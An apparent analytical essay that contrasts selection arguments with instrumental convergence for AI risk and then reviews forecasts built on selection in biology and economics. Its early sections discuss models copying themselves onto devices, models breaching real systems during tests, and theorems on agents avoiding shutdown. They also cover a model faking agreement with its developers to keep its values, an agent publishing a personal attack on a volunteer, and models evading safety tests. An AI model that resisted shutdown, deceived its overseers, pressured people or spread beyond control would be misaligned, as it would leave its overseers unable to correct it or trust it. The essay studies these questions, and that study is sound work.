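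In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves among internet-connected household devices. Such a replicator would be hard to stop because there would be "no centralized point to shut off", according to a statement in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The company advised people to make their systems harder to break into and to prepare for replicators to persist.

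This was a forecast. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the small models could manage many of the steps but not the whole process. Anthropic expected them to manage the whole process by the end of the year. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had made it easy for them. His objection is a good reason to doubt that current models would spread on their own initiative, but it is less reassuring about people who might give them the same instruction.

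Selection would require time and heritable variation as well as copying. Anthropic expected the number of infected devices to double every few days. If a generation took three days, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage would need about nine months to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population. Exact copies of one model would not differ in any heritable way, but differences in the instructions or notes they carried with them could supply the variation.

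Nobody has publicly documented an AI system sustaining itself by making copies outside a laboratory. In July 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This was a serious failure of containment, but a model can act outside its test environment without leaving copies of itself there.

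AI companies have begun to discuss industry-wide restraint. Scientific American reported that Anthropic has said the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Such an agreement would bring some central control to the most capable closed models if every leading laboratory joined and kept to it.

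However, limiting what AI systems can do is different from controlling how they copy. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect evolving AI systems to become dangerous well before they match people in every kind of thinking. An agreement about the most powerful models would not cover a small open-weight model that copied itself between household devices.

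## How selection arguments differ from instrumental convergence

A small model could spread between household devices without wanting anything. Instrumental convergence, a better-known argument for expecting power-seeking AI, starts instead with a single capable agent that wants something and plans ahead. It holds that such agents would seek the same means, such as survival and resources, even if they had very different final goals (what they want for its own sake).

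Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to improve themselves, and he expected almost all of them to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains self-protection with the example of a robot told to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if it is dead.

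*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, we can't assume that a very intelligent system will have kind goals, but we can still predict some of its behaviour. An agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have reason to get more computers and to stop people from switching it off.

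An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent might pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take the risk from AI seriously, note that states also seek power without destroying every rival.

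### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state brings a reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

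Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward that an agent starting in *s* can collect. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. E is the average over many possible sets of rewards. A state therefore has high power if an agent could do well from there with many different goals.

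Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent does best to avoid it in the other 18. With 1,000 states, it would do best to avoid shutdown in 99.9 per cent of the assignments. The agent doesn't need to fear death for this to hold, because shutdown is only one option among many.

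Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the agent could settle in at least one other state, at least as many reward assignments favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that at least three-quarters of the assignments favour avoiding shutdown in the original paper's small example. It also extends the result to many agents that choose imperfectly, provided that changing their targets can redirect their choices.

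The original theorems assume optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. They also need certain symmetries between the agent's options, and the shutdown result applies to agents that care about the long run. Foresight matters because, in the original example, an agent that cares only about its next reward is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, even though one offers more options. Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. In a later version, they also say that a reward function describes a trained agent's goals only in some cases.

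Thorstad objects to drawing conclusions from the number of options. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it harmlessly counts sheep. Dreamland has the most options, so by the same reasoning most sets of rewards favour going there. If a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, we can learn little from the number of states about which it will choose. Similarly, a man who helps an old woman across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most ways of rearranging his values would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he narrowly avoided becoming a criminal.

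This is a good objection to treating the share of reward functions as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it by acknowledging that designers try to specify good rewards. The theorems still show that a long-term planner's willingness to be shut down doesn't follow from planning well, so it has to come from something else, such as its training.

### Agents with unknown goals

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Unlike the agent in the shutdown example, Sia can care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For instance, she might prefer to keep calculating pi without stopping to seize more computers. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

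He does find three biases. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. In many multi-step decisions, she also tends to keep her present desires and to favour choices that lead to more choices later. For example, suppose she can choose between two prizes if she keeps her desires, but will certainly take the first if she changes them. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible results, so if each result is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep them two times out of three.

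These biases don't amount to a general drive for survival or power. The bias towards later choices can favour playing Russian roulette if survivors get to choose again whether to play and declining ends the game. Gallow calls the convergence thesis "mostly false" but sees some truth in it. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent does not act irrationally by changing its goal, since it no longer has the old goal to neglect.

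*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more favourable to the instrumental convergence thesis. Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it had died.

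But many options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one prefers A, because A guarantees it a good result and B gives it only a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers B, because a half is better than a third. We can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

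Tarsney thinks the problem matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything would help with almost any goal. If AI systems face strong rivals and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. For example, if a group of friends would all accept whatever pizza any one of them chose, each friend has complete power over the order.

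Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because Gallow's hypothetical agent, Sia, may dislike the act of seeking power. Tarsney's main model leaves out such preferences, but he suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. Both philosophers use random goals to represent our ignorance, and neither shows that real AI systems have random goals. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. That suggests its training had given it some relevant values, although a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about how an agent would act over a long task.

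### Different premises and predictions

| | Instrumental convergence | Selection argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The agent wants something that power or survival would help it achieve | None needed |
| Foresight | The agent can see that they would help | None needed |
| Opportunity | The agent can gain them at an acceptable cost | Some variants can leave more copies than others |
| Population | One agent is enough | Several systems that differ in the trait |
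| Heredity | None needed | Later systems inherit some of the difference |
| Generations | None needed | Enough for the trait to spread |

Instrumental convergence could apply to the first capable agent anyone builds. If a company made only one agent, and it broke into a data centre to finish its task, selection among agents could not explain the break-in. Selection can explain how the parasitic programs in Tierra spread, but convergence does not apply to them because they have no goals or foresight.

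The two arguments can also predict different behaviour from the same agent. If an agent cares only about its task and a replacement would finish it equally well, the agent has no instrumental reason to resist shutdown. But if its predecessors left more successors because they resisted, it may have inherited the habit. If companies withdraw every model they catch resisting, selection would make resistance rarer, but a planning agent might still resist if it thought the result was worth the risk.

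Researchers could test for instrumental convergence and selection separately. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent's behaviour changes with what it has to gain, so they could keep the model fixed and vary how much a shutdown would harm its task. Selection predicts a trend over time towards the traits of versions that are copied more, so they would have to follow many versions and record which left more successors.

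### What one misbehaving agent shows

An OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer after he rejected its contribution to a software project. The attack fits the instrumental convergence argument quite well, since the agent had a task, the volunteer was blocking it, and pressure might have made him give in. But to show that the agent reasoned this way, researchers would have to rule out simpler explanations, such as an instruction in its text files or imitation of quarrels between programmers.

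Imitation is a serious alternative explanation for reported cases of self-preservation in language models. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, thinks it explains them better than any drive of the models' own. The models learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who wanted to stay alive. An imitated threat can do as much harm as a calculated one, but an imitating model might make threats that gain it nothing and fail to make threats that would gain it a lot.

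The attack is much weaker evidence about selection. To tell whether selection favors aggression, we would need to know whether similar agents differed in their readiness to attack people, whether their successors inherited the difference, and whether the aggressive ones left more copies. Even if admirers copied this agent's text files because of the attack, that one case of reproduction would not show that aggression usually helps agents spread.

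Counting one incident as evidence for both arguments is therefore a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that convergence will make AI dangerous and, independently, a 10 per cent chance that selection will. The chance of at least one is 19 per cent. She then reads about an incident that is four times as likely if the first danger is real, but equally likely whether or not the second is. Her estimate for convergence should rise to 31 per cent and her estimate for selection should stay at 10, which puts the chance of at least one at 38 per cent. If she raises both estimates to 31, she gets 52 per cent, which is 14 points more than the evidence supports.

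Training alone can make shutdown resistance rise across models, and so could better planning. This rise would support selection only if the models that resisted shutdown more had also left more successors.

### How the two processes could combine

An agent with almost any large task could benefit from copying itself. An agent that wanted more digits of pi could get them faster with a thousand copies, so it might start copying itself without any history of selection. It would be the first replicator that a selection argument needs. If the copies varied and nobody controlled them, selection could then act on them.

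Selection might not favour the original goal. Suppose an agent that cares about calculating pi copies itself. Most of the copies spend a fifth of their income on calculating pi and the rest on making more copies, while a variant spends everything on copies. The variant leaves 25 per cent more successors, so it would go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 41 generations. Most of the original agent's descendants would then no longer care about pi.

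A capable agent could foresee this. If it wanted to preserve its goal, it would have a reason to check every copy and delete any that had changed. So if agents tend to protect their goals, that tendency would reduce the variation that selection needs. Whether the agent's descendants became selfish replicators would depend on how well it could control its copies.

Selection could also produce more systems to which the convergence argument might apply. Customers want agents that can finish long jobs without help, and companies copy the agents that do. Tarsney expects developers to build increasingly goal-directed systems because these could replace a lot of human labour. Selecting for persistence and planning would have this effect even if nobody preferred selfish agents.

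Some theorists argue that optimisation will turn any sufficiently advanced agent into a consistent maximiser of some goal, because inconsistent agents make avoidable losses and selection weeds them out. This argument uses selection to support the convergence theorems' assumption that agents are consistent maximisers. Tarsney is sceptical of it. If it works, the selection and convergence arguments are not independent, and an objection to the selection step would weaken both.

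People can also pursue instrumental goals on an AI system's behalf. Estep points out that companies already protect their models from attack, improve them, and buy chips and electricity to run them. A model can therefore gain protection and resources, and even spread, without seeking to. An observer who looked only at the results might attribute the company's goals to the model.

### Does deceiving the breeder presuppose selfishness?

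Boudry and Friederich object that the argument is circular, because a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness. The objection is fair if selection is supposed to explain the motive.

Instrumental reasoning could lead a model to deceive even if it isn't selfish at the start. Suppose a model wants to protect animals and learns that its developers plan to retrain it to care less about them. It might pretend to agree with the developers so that they don't change its goal. Its final goal is to protect animals, and it values its own continuation only as a means to that. Claude 3 Opus has occasionally schemed to protect its values, which suggests that something like this can happen.

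Selection could increase the share of models that hide their deception, because a test that removes open deceivers leaves the hidden ones. Instrumental reasoning might explain why hidden deceivers existed, and the test would explain why their share grew.

The reply avoids the circularity, but if Hendrycks used it, his argument would require models to have goals that outlast a conversation, some information about the developers' plans, and a tendency to preserve those goals. Evidence against any of these would then also count against his selection argument, at least where it relies on this kind of deception.

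He could also answer without mentioning goals. An accidental quirk that helps a model pass a safety test could spread because models with the quirk survive, just as deceptive markings spread among moths. This isn't circular either, since the deception starts without a motive. But the developers would have to keep missing the quirk, and the result might be a model that fools one particular test, which is very different from a model that plans to escape.

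### Which argument is stronger?

Boudry finds it strange that people who worry about AI rely more on instrumental convergence than on evolution. Selection has produced selfish creatures many times, but he writes in Quillette that convergence "rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled".

Boudry thinks the word "goal" obscures a difference between evolved animals and software. An animal's goals are drives tied to a sense of self that persist from one situation to the next, while software's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. He argues that most stories of AI takeover give AI the animal kind of goal without acknowledging the switch. Estep similarly says that language models contain goals as a river contains water, because each user brings a new one.

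The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends talk of drives as useful for predicting what AI systems do. This is reasonable if the predictions succeed. Even a system that keeps a goal for only one job may have a reason to avoid interruption during that job. But an agent that works for an hour and then stops has much less use for lasting power than one with plans for the next decade, so the case for instrumental convergence depends heavily on how long agents keep their goals.

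However, selection has a better record than instrumental convergence only where its conditions hold, and Boudry himself denies that they hold for AI today. Its success in nature makes it a good guide to what systems might become if they copied themselves with variation and without human control, but gives us much less reason to fear the next model from a company that decides which copies to run. Instrumental convergence requires fewer conditions. A single agent with a lasting goal, some foresight and an opportunity might be enough, although Gallow and Thorstad give good reasons to doubt that these would usually lead to a bid for power.

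Which argument is more convincing therefore depends on the system. Selection arguments are more useful for simple programs that copy themselves freely, because such programs may not have the goals that instrumental convergence assumes. For one powerful agent inside a company, convergence is the more relevant worry. The company could prevent selection among its agents by running only exact copies, but each copy might still have a reason to resist being switched off.

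## Selection forecasts in biology that failed, and some that succeeded

Selection has often produced selfish creatures, but biologists learned this mostly by explaining creatures that already existed. Predicting which trait will spread is harder. Scientists have made such forecasts about germs, animals and people for roughly a century, long enough to check some of them.

### Milder diseases

According to an old forecast, diseases grow milder over time because a germ that kills its host also destroys its own means of spreading. A textbook example is the myxoma virus, which gives its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, only a harmless skin tumour. But *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* cites a 1983 warning by Robert May and Roy Anderson, mathematical modellers of disease, that a germ is sure to end up harmless only if the harm it does doesn't affect how easily it spreads or how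 long its host stays infectious.

In European rabbits, the same virus causes a deadly disease called myxomatosis. Australia released it in 1950 to control wild rabbits, using a strain that killed an estimated 99.8 per cent of the animals it infected. For decades afterwards, Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected virus from the field and tested it on laboratory rabbits. Wild rabbits were evolving too, so death rates in the wild would have reflected changes in both the virus and its host.

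The myxoma virus did become milder, but it remained deadly. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly weaker strains dominated within two years, even though people kept releasing the original. These strains still killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits. They spread better because the rabbits lived longer, giving mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from the rabbits' skin. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports that most of the weakened strains that replaced the original killed 70 to 95 per cent of infected rabbits. Virulence, the severity of the disease a germ causes, then stayed mostly at an intermediate level until 1981.

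Anderson and May's model explains how selection can stop halfway. In its standard form, the number of new infections that one infected animal causes in a population without immunity is

*R*₀ = *βN* / (*μ* + *α* + *γ*)

Here *N* is the number of animals that could catch the disease, and *β* is the rate at which an infected animal passes it to each of them. The denominator adds the rates at which infections end through death from other causes (*μ*), death from the disease (*α*) and recovery (*γ*). If *α* could fall without changing the other terms, infections would last longer, *R*₀ would rise, and selection would favor the mildest strain. But a strain that multiplies faster may kill its host sooner and also put more virus in the skin, where mosquitoes bite. In that case *β* rises with *α*, and the strain that spreads best may be fairly deadly.

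Suppose three strains compete, and an animal that has had one is immune to the others. Death from other causes and recovery together end 2 per cent of infections a day. The remaining figures are also invented:

| Strain | New infections per day | Average length of infection | Infected animals that the disease kills | *R*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 40 days | 20% | 4 |
| Intermediate | 0.3 | 20 days | 60% | 6 |
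| Severe | 0.4 | 10 days | 80% | 4 |

The intermediate strain wins, although it kills three in five infected animals. If all three strains caused 0.3 new infections a day, the mild one would win easily, with an *R*₀ of 12.

Selection can also shift back towards severe strains. By the 1990s, wild Australian rabbits mostly recovered easily from the original strain. This resistance probably favoured a more virulent virus, because a resistant rabbit soon clears a weak strain. In the example, if recovery ended a further 20 per cent of infections a day, the severe strain would have an *R*₀ of 1.33 and the intermediate one 1.2. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes a possible rise in more virulent strains where rabbits were highly resistant, and a very different form of the disease by the 1990s.

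Boudry brings this forecast into the AI debate, writing that "viruses often evolve to become less lethal over time". The word "often" makes the claim defensible, but whether it applies to self-copying AI depends on how harm affects copying. A program that crashes a computer before copying itself would lose out to a gentler one, but a program that empties its victim's bank account after copying itself would not be at that disadvantage. Even where the virus and its host did reach a balance, the host suffered heavy losses. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that myxomatosis cut rabbit numbers by more than 90 per cent.

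### Drug resistance after withdrawal

Drug resistance often puts bacteria at a disadvantage, for instance by slowing their growth. This led to the forecast that if doctors stop using a drug, strains resistant to it should lose their advantage and gradually disappear.

Resistance to sulphonamides, a group of antibacterial drugs, was expected to decline after Britain restricted their use. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (Enne, 2001) compared samples of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from patients at the Royal London Hospital. Between 1991 and 1999, sulphonamide prescriptions fell from 320,000 a year to 7,000, while resistance rose from 39.7 to 46.0 per cent of samples. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 13.3, so the rise could be chance, but a fall of more than a point is unlikely. One resistance gene, *sulII*, clearly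 became more common, rising from 26.7 to 36.5 per cent.

Bean, Livermore and colleagues, in *Resistance among Escherichia coli to sulphonamides and other antimicrobials*, returned to the same hospital in 2004. Resistance was still high, according to Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, a review of what happens to resistance when drug use changes. (Pennings gives much larger prescription totals than Enne, but both sets of figures imply a fall of about 98 per cent.)

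Enne's main explanation is that *sulII* sits on large plasmids, pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, together with genes for resistance to other drugs. When a patient takes one of those drugs, bacteria with the plasmid survive, and *sulII* with them. Suppose *sulII* reduces a bacterium's offspring by 1 per cent per generation. This effect alone would reduce resistance from 40 per cent to 4 per cent in about 276 generations. If the other genes on the plasmid raise the number of offspring by 1 per cent, the two effects almost exactly cancel, and resistance stays about the same. A harmful line in an AI agent's prompt could persist in the same way if people copied the whole prompt for the sake of a useful line.

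Pennings thinks that sulphonamide resistance may also have put the bacteria at no disadvantage, and that continued use of the drugs in animals may have kept it common. The forecast assumed a disadvantage that nobody had shown to exist under the conditions the bacteria lived in.

The same forecast did well in other cases. Malawi stopped using the malaria drug chloroquine in 1993, and resistance to it fell dramatically over the next ten years. In Vietnam, resistance to the malaria drug piperaquine fell from above 80 per cent to almost nothing within a year and a half after the drug was replaced as the main treatment. China banned the antibiotic colistin in pig farming in 2017. Resistance in *E. coli* from pigs fell from nearly 50 per cent in 2015 to below 5 per cent in 2018, though it had started falling before the ban, for unknown reasons.

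Results can differ even for one drug. Chloroquine resistance remains very high in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Pennings suggests several possible reasons, including informal use of the drug and a resistance mutation that does not reduce the parasite's fitness there. In Sweden, one county cut its use of the antibiotic trimethoprim by about 85 per cent for two years, and resistance barely fell.

Pennings argues that resistance will decline only if it reduces fitness, later mutations have not removed that disadvantage, and use of the drug actually falls. Resistant strains must also not keep arriving from elsewhere, and susceptible variants must be available and free of linked genes that reduce their fitness. A forecaster could check most of these conditions before a ban, but the claim that resistance reduces fitness covers only the first.

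### Cattell's forecast of falling intelligence

In the 1930s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell forecast that average intelligence in Britain would fall because less intelligent parents had larger families. An article in The Spectator (1937) gave his premises. A survey of children in one industrial city and one rural area had found lower test scores in larger families, and general ability was thought to be largely inherited. Cattell combined these premises with observed birth rates to predict a loss of about one IQ point every ten years. The article called for measures to reduce births among the least intelligent quarter of the population and raise them in the more intelligent half, as many supporters of eugenics did at the time.

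Scotland was unusually well placed to check the forecast because in 1932 it had given an intelligence test to almost every child born in 1921, a total of 87,498. In 1947 it gave the same test to 70,805 children born in 1936 to find out whether scores had fallen. At the rate of decline Cattell forecast, the second group should have scored about one and a half IQ points lower than the first. Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947* reports that the average instead rose from 34.5 out of 76 to 36.7.

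Most people involved had expected a decline, as Ramsden (2007) explains in *A differential paradox*, and the link between test scores and family size had persisted. Godfrey Thomson, who devised the test, was not sure that the forecast had failed. Deary reports in *An intelligent Scotland* that Thomson suspected the public had become more familiar with such tests, which could have raised scores and hidden a real decline.

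The surveys also had trouble measuring selection, because they sampled schoolchildren and so missed adults who had no children. Suppose ten adults with low scores have 20 children, but five of the adults have four each and the other five have none. Ten adults with high scores have two children each. Both groups leave 20 children, so there is no selection. Yet if children tend to score like their parents, a school survey will find lower scores in families of four than in families of two. In 1962, researchers who counted childless adults as well as parents found almost no overall relation between intelligence and number of children.

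More recent work does find selection of the kind Cattell had in mind, at least in some populations. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a score for 109,120 Icelanders from genetic variants associated with longer schooling. People with higher scores had slightly fewer children, mainly because they started having them later. From the part of the genetic influence that the score captured, the researchers estimated a loss of 0.038 IQ points per decade. Assuming the rest behaved the same way, they extrapolated to a loss of 0.30 points per decade.

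They compared this with an estimate that IQ scores rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3.0 points per decade. This rise, known as the Flynn effect, is ten times as large and in the opposite direction. In terms of the Price equation, if selection contributed −0.3 points per decade to a total change of +3.0, everything else must have contributed +3.3. The figures come from different populations, so the calculation is only an illustration.

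Genes change far too slowly to explain so large a rise in IQ scores, and many researchers attribute it to changes in society and technology. The scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991 first rose and later fell. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) tested explanations for these changes by comparing brothers. If the scores of younger and older brothers differ in line with the national trend, the trend can't be due to which parents have more children, since brothers have the same parents. The study concluded that the environment caused both the rise and the fall.

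Cattell's forecast failed because it left out environmental change. High heritability did not justify leaving it out, because heritability describes differences among people living under a given set of conditions. Better schooling or health can raise everyone's scores without changing how they rank.

Selection itself also depends on social conditions. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied about 410,000 people in Britain and also found weak selection against genetic variants linked to education. But the effects were concentrated among people with lower incomes and less schooling, and they were reversed among women who had their first child later. Anyone who extends today's figure over centuries must assume that incomes, schooling and the age of parenthood will keep affecting family size as they do now.

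### Missing responses in wild animals

Biologists who follow wild animals for decades can estimate how heritable a trait is and how strongly selection favours it. The breeder's equation uses both estimates to predict how the trait should change. Merilä, Sheldon and Kruuk reviewed such studies in 2001 and discussed why the predicted change so often failed to appear. Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues call this the "stasis paradox" in *Bigger Is Fitter?* (2017) and say that a lack of visible change seems normal in wild vertebrates.

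In their own study, even the predicted direction of change was wrong. Heavier animals in a population of wild rodents had higher fitness, so one would expect the population to evolve towards greater weight. It evolved towards lower weight instead, and the researchers concluded that the decline was adaptive. A good food supply can make animals both heavy and successful without selection favouring genes for heaviness. Outside conditions seemed to link weight and survival in a similar way in the fairy-wrens that Hajduk and colleagues studied.

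Perhaps wild populations have little genetic variation in fitness for selection to act on. Biologists measure this variation as the additive genetic variance in relative fitness. A value of 0.1 means selection alone would raise average fitness by about 10 per cent in one generation, although bad weather or disease could cancel the gain. *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness* (McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues, 2014) found very little of this variance in North American red squirrels. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) used 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns. Its estimates were effectively zero but very uncertain, and the study might have missed even a fair amount of variation in one component of lifetime fitness.

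By contrast, in a much broader study of 19 wild bird and mammal populations (*Science*, 2022), Bonnet and colleagues found that genetic variance in fitness differed between populations but was often substantial. On average, it was about twice as high as earlier estimates.

This makes the paradox less puzzling. A population may be adapting quickly through traits nobody is measuring, such as resistance to a parasite, while the leg length that biologists record every spring stays the same. A forecaster can use genetic variance in fitness to estimate how fast selection can act, but not to predict which trait will change.

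### The emergence of drug resistance

In 1945, when Alexander Fleming received a Nobel Prize for discovering penicillin, he warned that people who took too little of it could make their microbes resistant. The general forecast that heavy use of a drug will favour any germs that survive it has a very good record.

Resistance to sulphonamides appeared soon after doctors began using them. *Antimicrobial Drug Resistance in Escherichia coli from Humans and Food Animals* tested 1,729 *E. coli* samples collected in the United States between 1950 and 2002 and found that resistance to sulphonamides rose steadily. Chloroquine resistance began to spread in the 1950s and had reached most countries with malaria by the 1990s. When doctors first treated HIV with one, two or three drugs of a single class, the virus evolved resistance quickly in almost every patient.

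Here the forecaster knows the selective force and has good reason to think it strong, since the drug kills susceptible germs or stops them multiplying. A laboratory can measure resistance by growing a sample with the drug. Germs also pass through many generations quickly, and in most of these cases nobody was successfully breeding them for susceptibility. The forecast that sulphonamide resistance would fade concerned the same trait in the same bacterium, also over many generations, but it relied on a supposed disadvantage of resistance rather than on a drug's known effect.

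The theory also correctly predicted how people could change the outcome. Suppose that, for each of three drugs, one virus in 100,000 is resistant, and that resistance to one drug gives no protection against the others. A patient may well have viruses that resist any single drug, but only one virus in a million billion would resist all three. From about 1996, doctors combined HIV drugs from different classes, and resistance became much less common. In Germany, the share of new infections that were resistant to the oldest class of drugs also fell.

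The forecast does not include a timetable for resistance. HIV can evolve resistance within one patient, while chloroquine resistance took decades to spread around the world.

### Fisher's sex ratio

Most animals with two sexes produce roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters, although far fewer males could fertilise all the females. R. A. Fisher explained why in his 1930 book on natural selection. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males as a group have as many offspring as the females. If males are rarer, the average male has more offspring than the average female.

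Suppose a generation consists of 40 males and 60 females, who produce 120 young. The males average three each and the females two. A parent with ten sons can expect 30 grandchildren, while a parent with ten daughters can expect only 20. Any heritable tendency to have sons will spread, which makes males more common and shrinks their advantage. The advantage disappears when the sexes are equally common, and if males become too common, selection favours daughters. (Fisher's full argument concerns the resources parents spend on each sex, so if sons cost more to raise, equal spending produces fewer of them.)

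Fisher's principle makes a stronger prediction than "resistance will rise", because it gives the sex ratio at which selection stops. The prediction also doesn't depend on knowing which genes are involved. In 1998, Carvalho and colleagues tested it in *An experimental demonstration of Fisher's principle*, using populations of fruit flies that started with 16 per cent males. The proportion of males rose as predicted, reaching 32 per cent after 49 generations, but the researchers calculated that the flies would need about 330 generations to reach 49 per cent.

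Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In 1967, W. D. Hamilton modelled what happens when they compete only locally. In some parasitic wasps, a few females lay their eggs in one place, and the young mate there before the daughters leave. If a mother has many sons, they mostly compete with one another. In the simplest version of Hamilton's model, if *n* mothers share a place, the share of sons should be (*n* − 1)/2*n*. That is 25 per cent for two mothers and 45 per cent for ten, approaching half as *n* grows. Many such wasps do produce far more daughters than sons. The exception supports the theory because changing one stated assumption gives a new prediction that biologists can check.

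### How representative these cases are

These famous cases are not a random sample, so nobody can use them to calculate a success rate for selection forecasts. Forecasts that fail in surprising ways get into textbooks, while thousands of farmers and laboratory workers correctly expect a response to selection every year without anyone writing about it. Bias can also favor successes. Pennings deliberately collected cases in which drug resistance declined, and warns that researchers may never publish the attempts that failed.

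Wild populations sometimes adapt quickly. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* lists evolved tolerance of soil metals, severe drought, predators and herbicides within 5 to 20 generations. These were harsh new conditions, and much less is known about how fast populations adapt under ordinary ones. Selection forecasts may therefore be more reliable when a single strong pressure acts on a population that already contains variants able to withstand it.

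The warning that imperfect containment of AI would select for evasion fits this description fairly well, if there is a varied population of self-copying agents. The forecast that commercial AI will gradually become more selfish is more like Cattell's. It concerns a complex trait under selection of unknown strength, and developers may change that trait far more between versions than selection does.

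## Selection forecasts in economics and what became of them

Commercial AI systems spread through markets, and economists have applied selection arguments to markets since at least 1950. Their best-known forecast was that competition would leave only firms that behave as if they maximised profit. Other forecasts were that competition would drive out employers who discriminate, and that it would make dangerous technologies less safe.

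### Alchian and Friedman

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit, although no manager can know in advance which decision will be most profitable. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, tried to do without the assumption. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where cars will still be moving a day later, even though the travellers didn't know where the petrol was. Alchian argued that an economist who knows what firms need to survive can similarly predict which kinds of firm will become common.

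He applied this to a rise in wages. Suppose every employer truthfully says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already had few workers for their amount of machinery now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine, as the textbooks predict, although no firm changed its workforce.

Alchian noted that a firm needs a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit, just as the winner of a race needs only to beat the other runners. Selection can also favor only practices that firms have tried. And long survival is poor evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be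 playing after ten years, and anyone who interviewed only those players might mistake their luck for skill.

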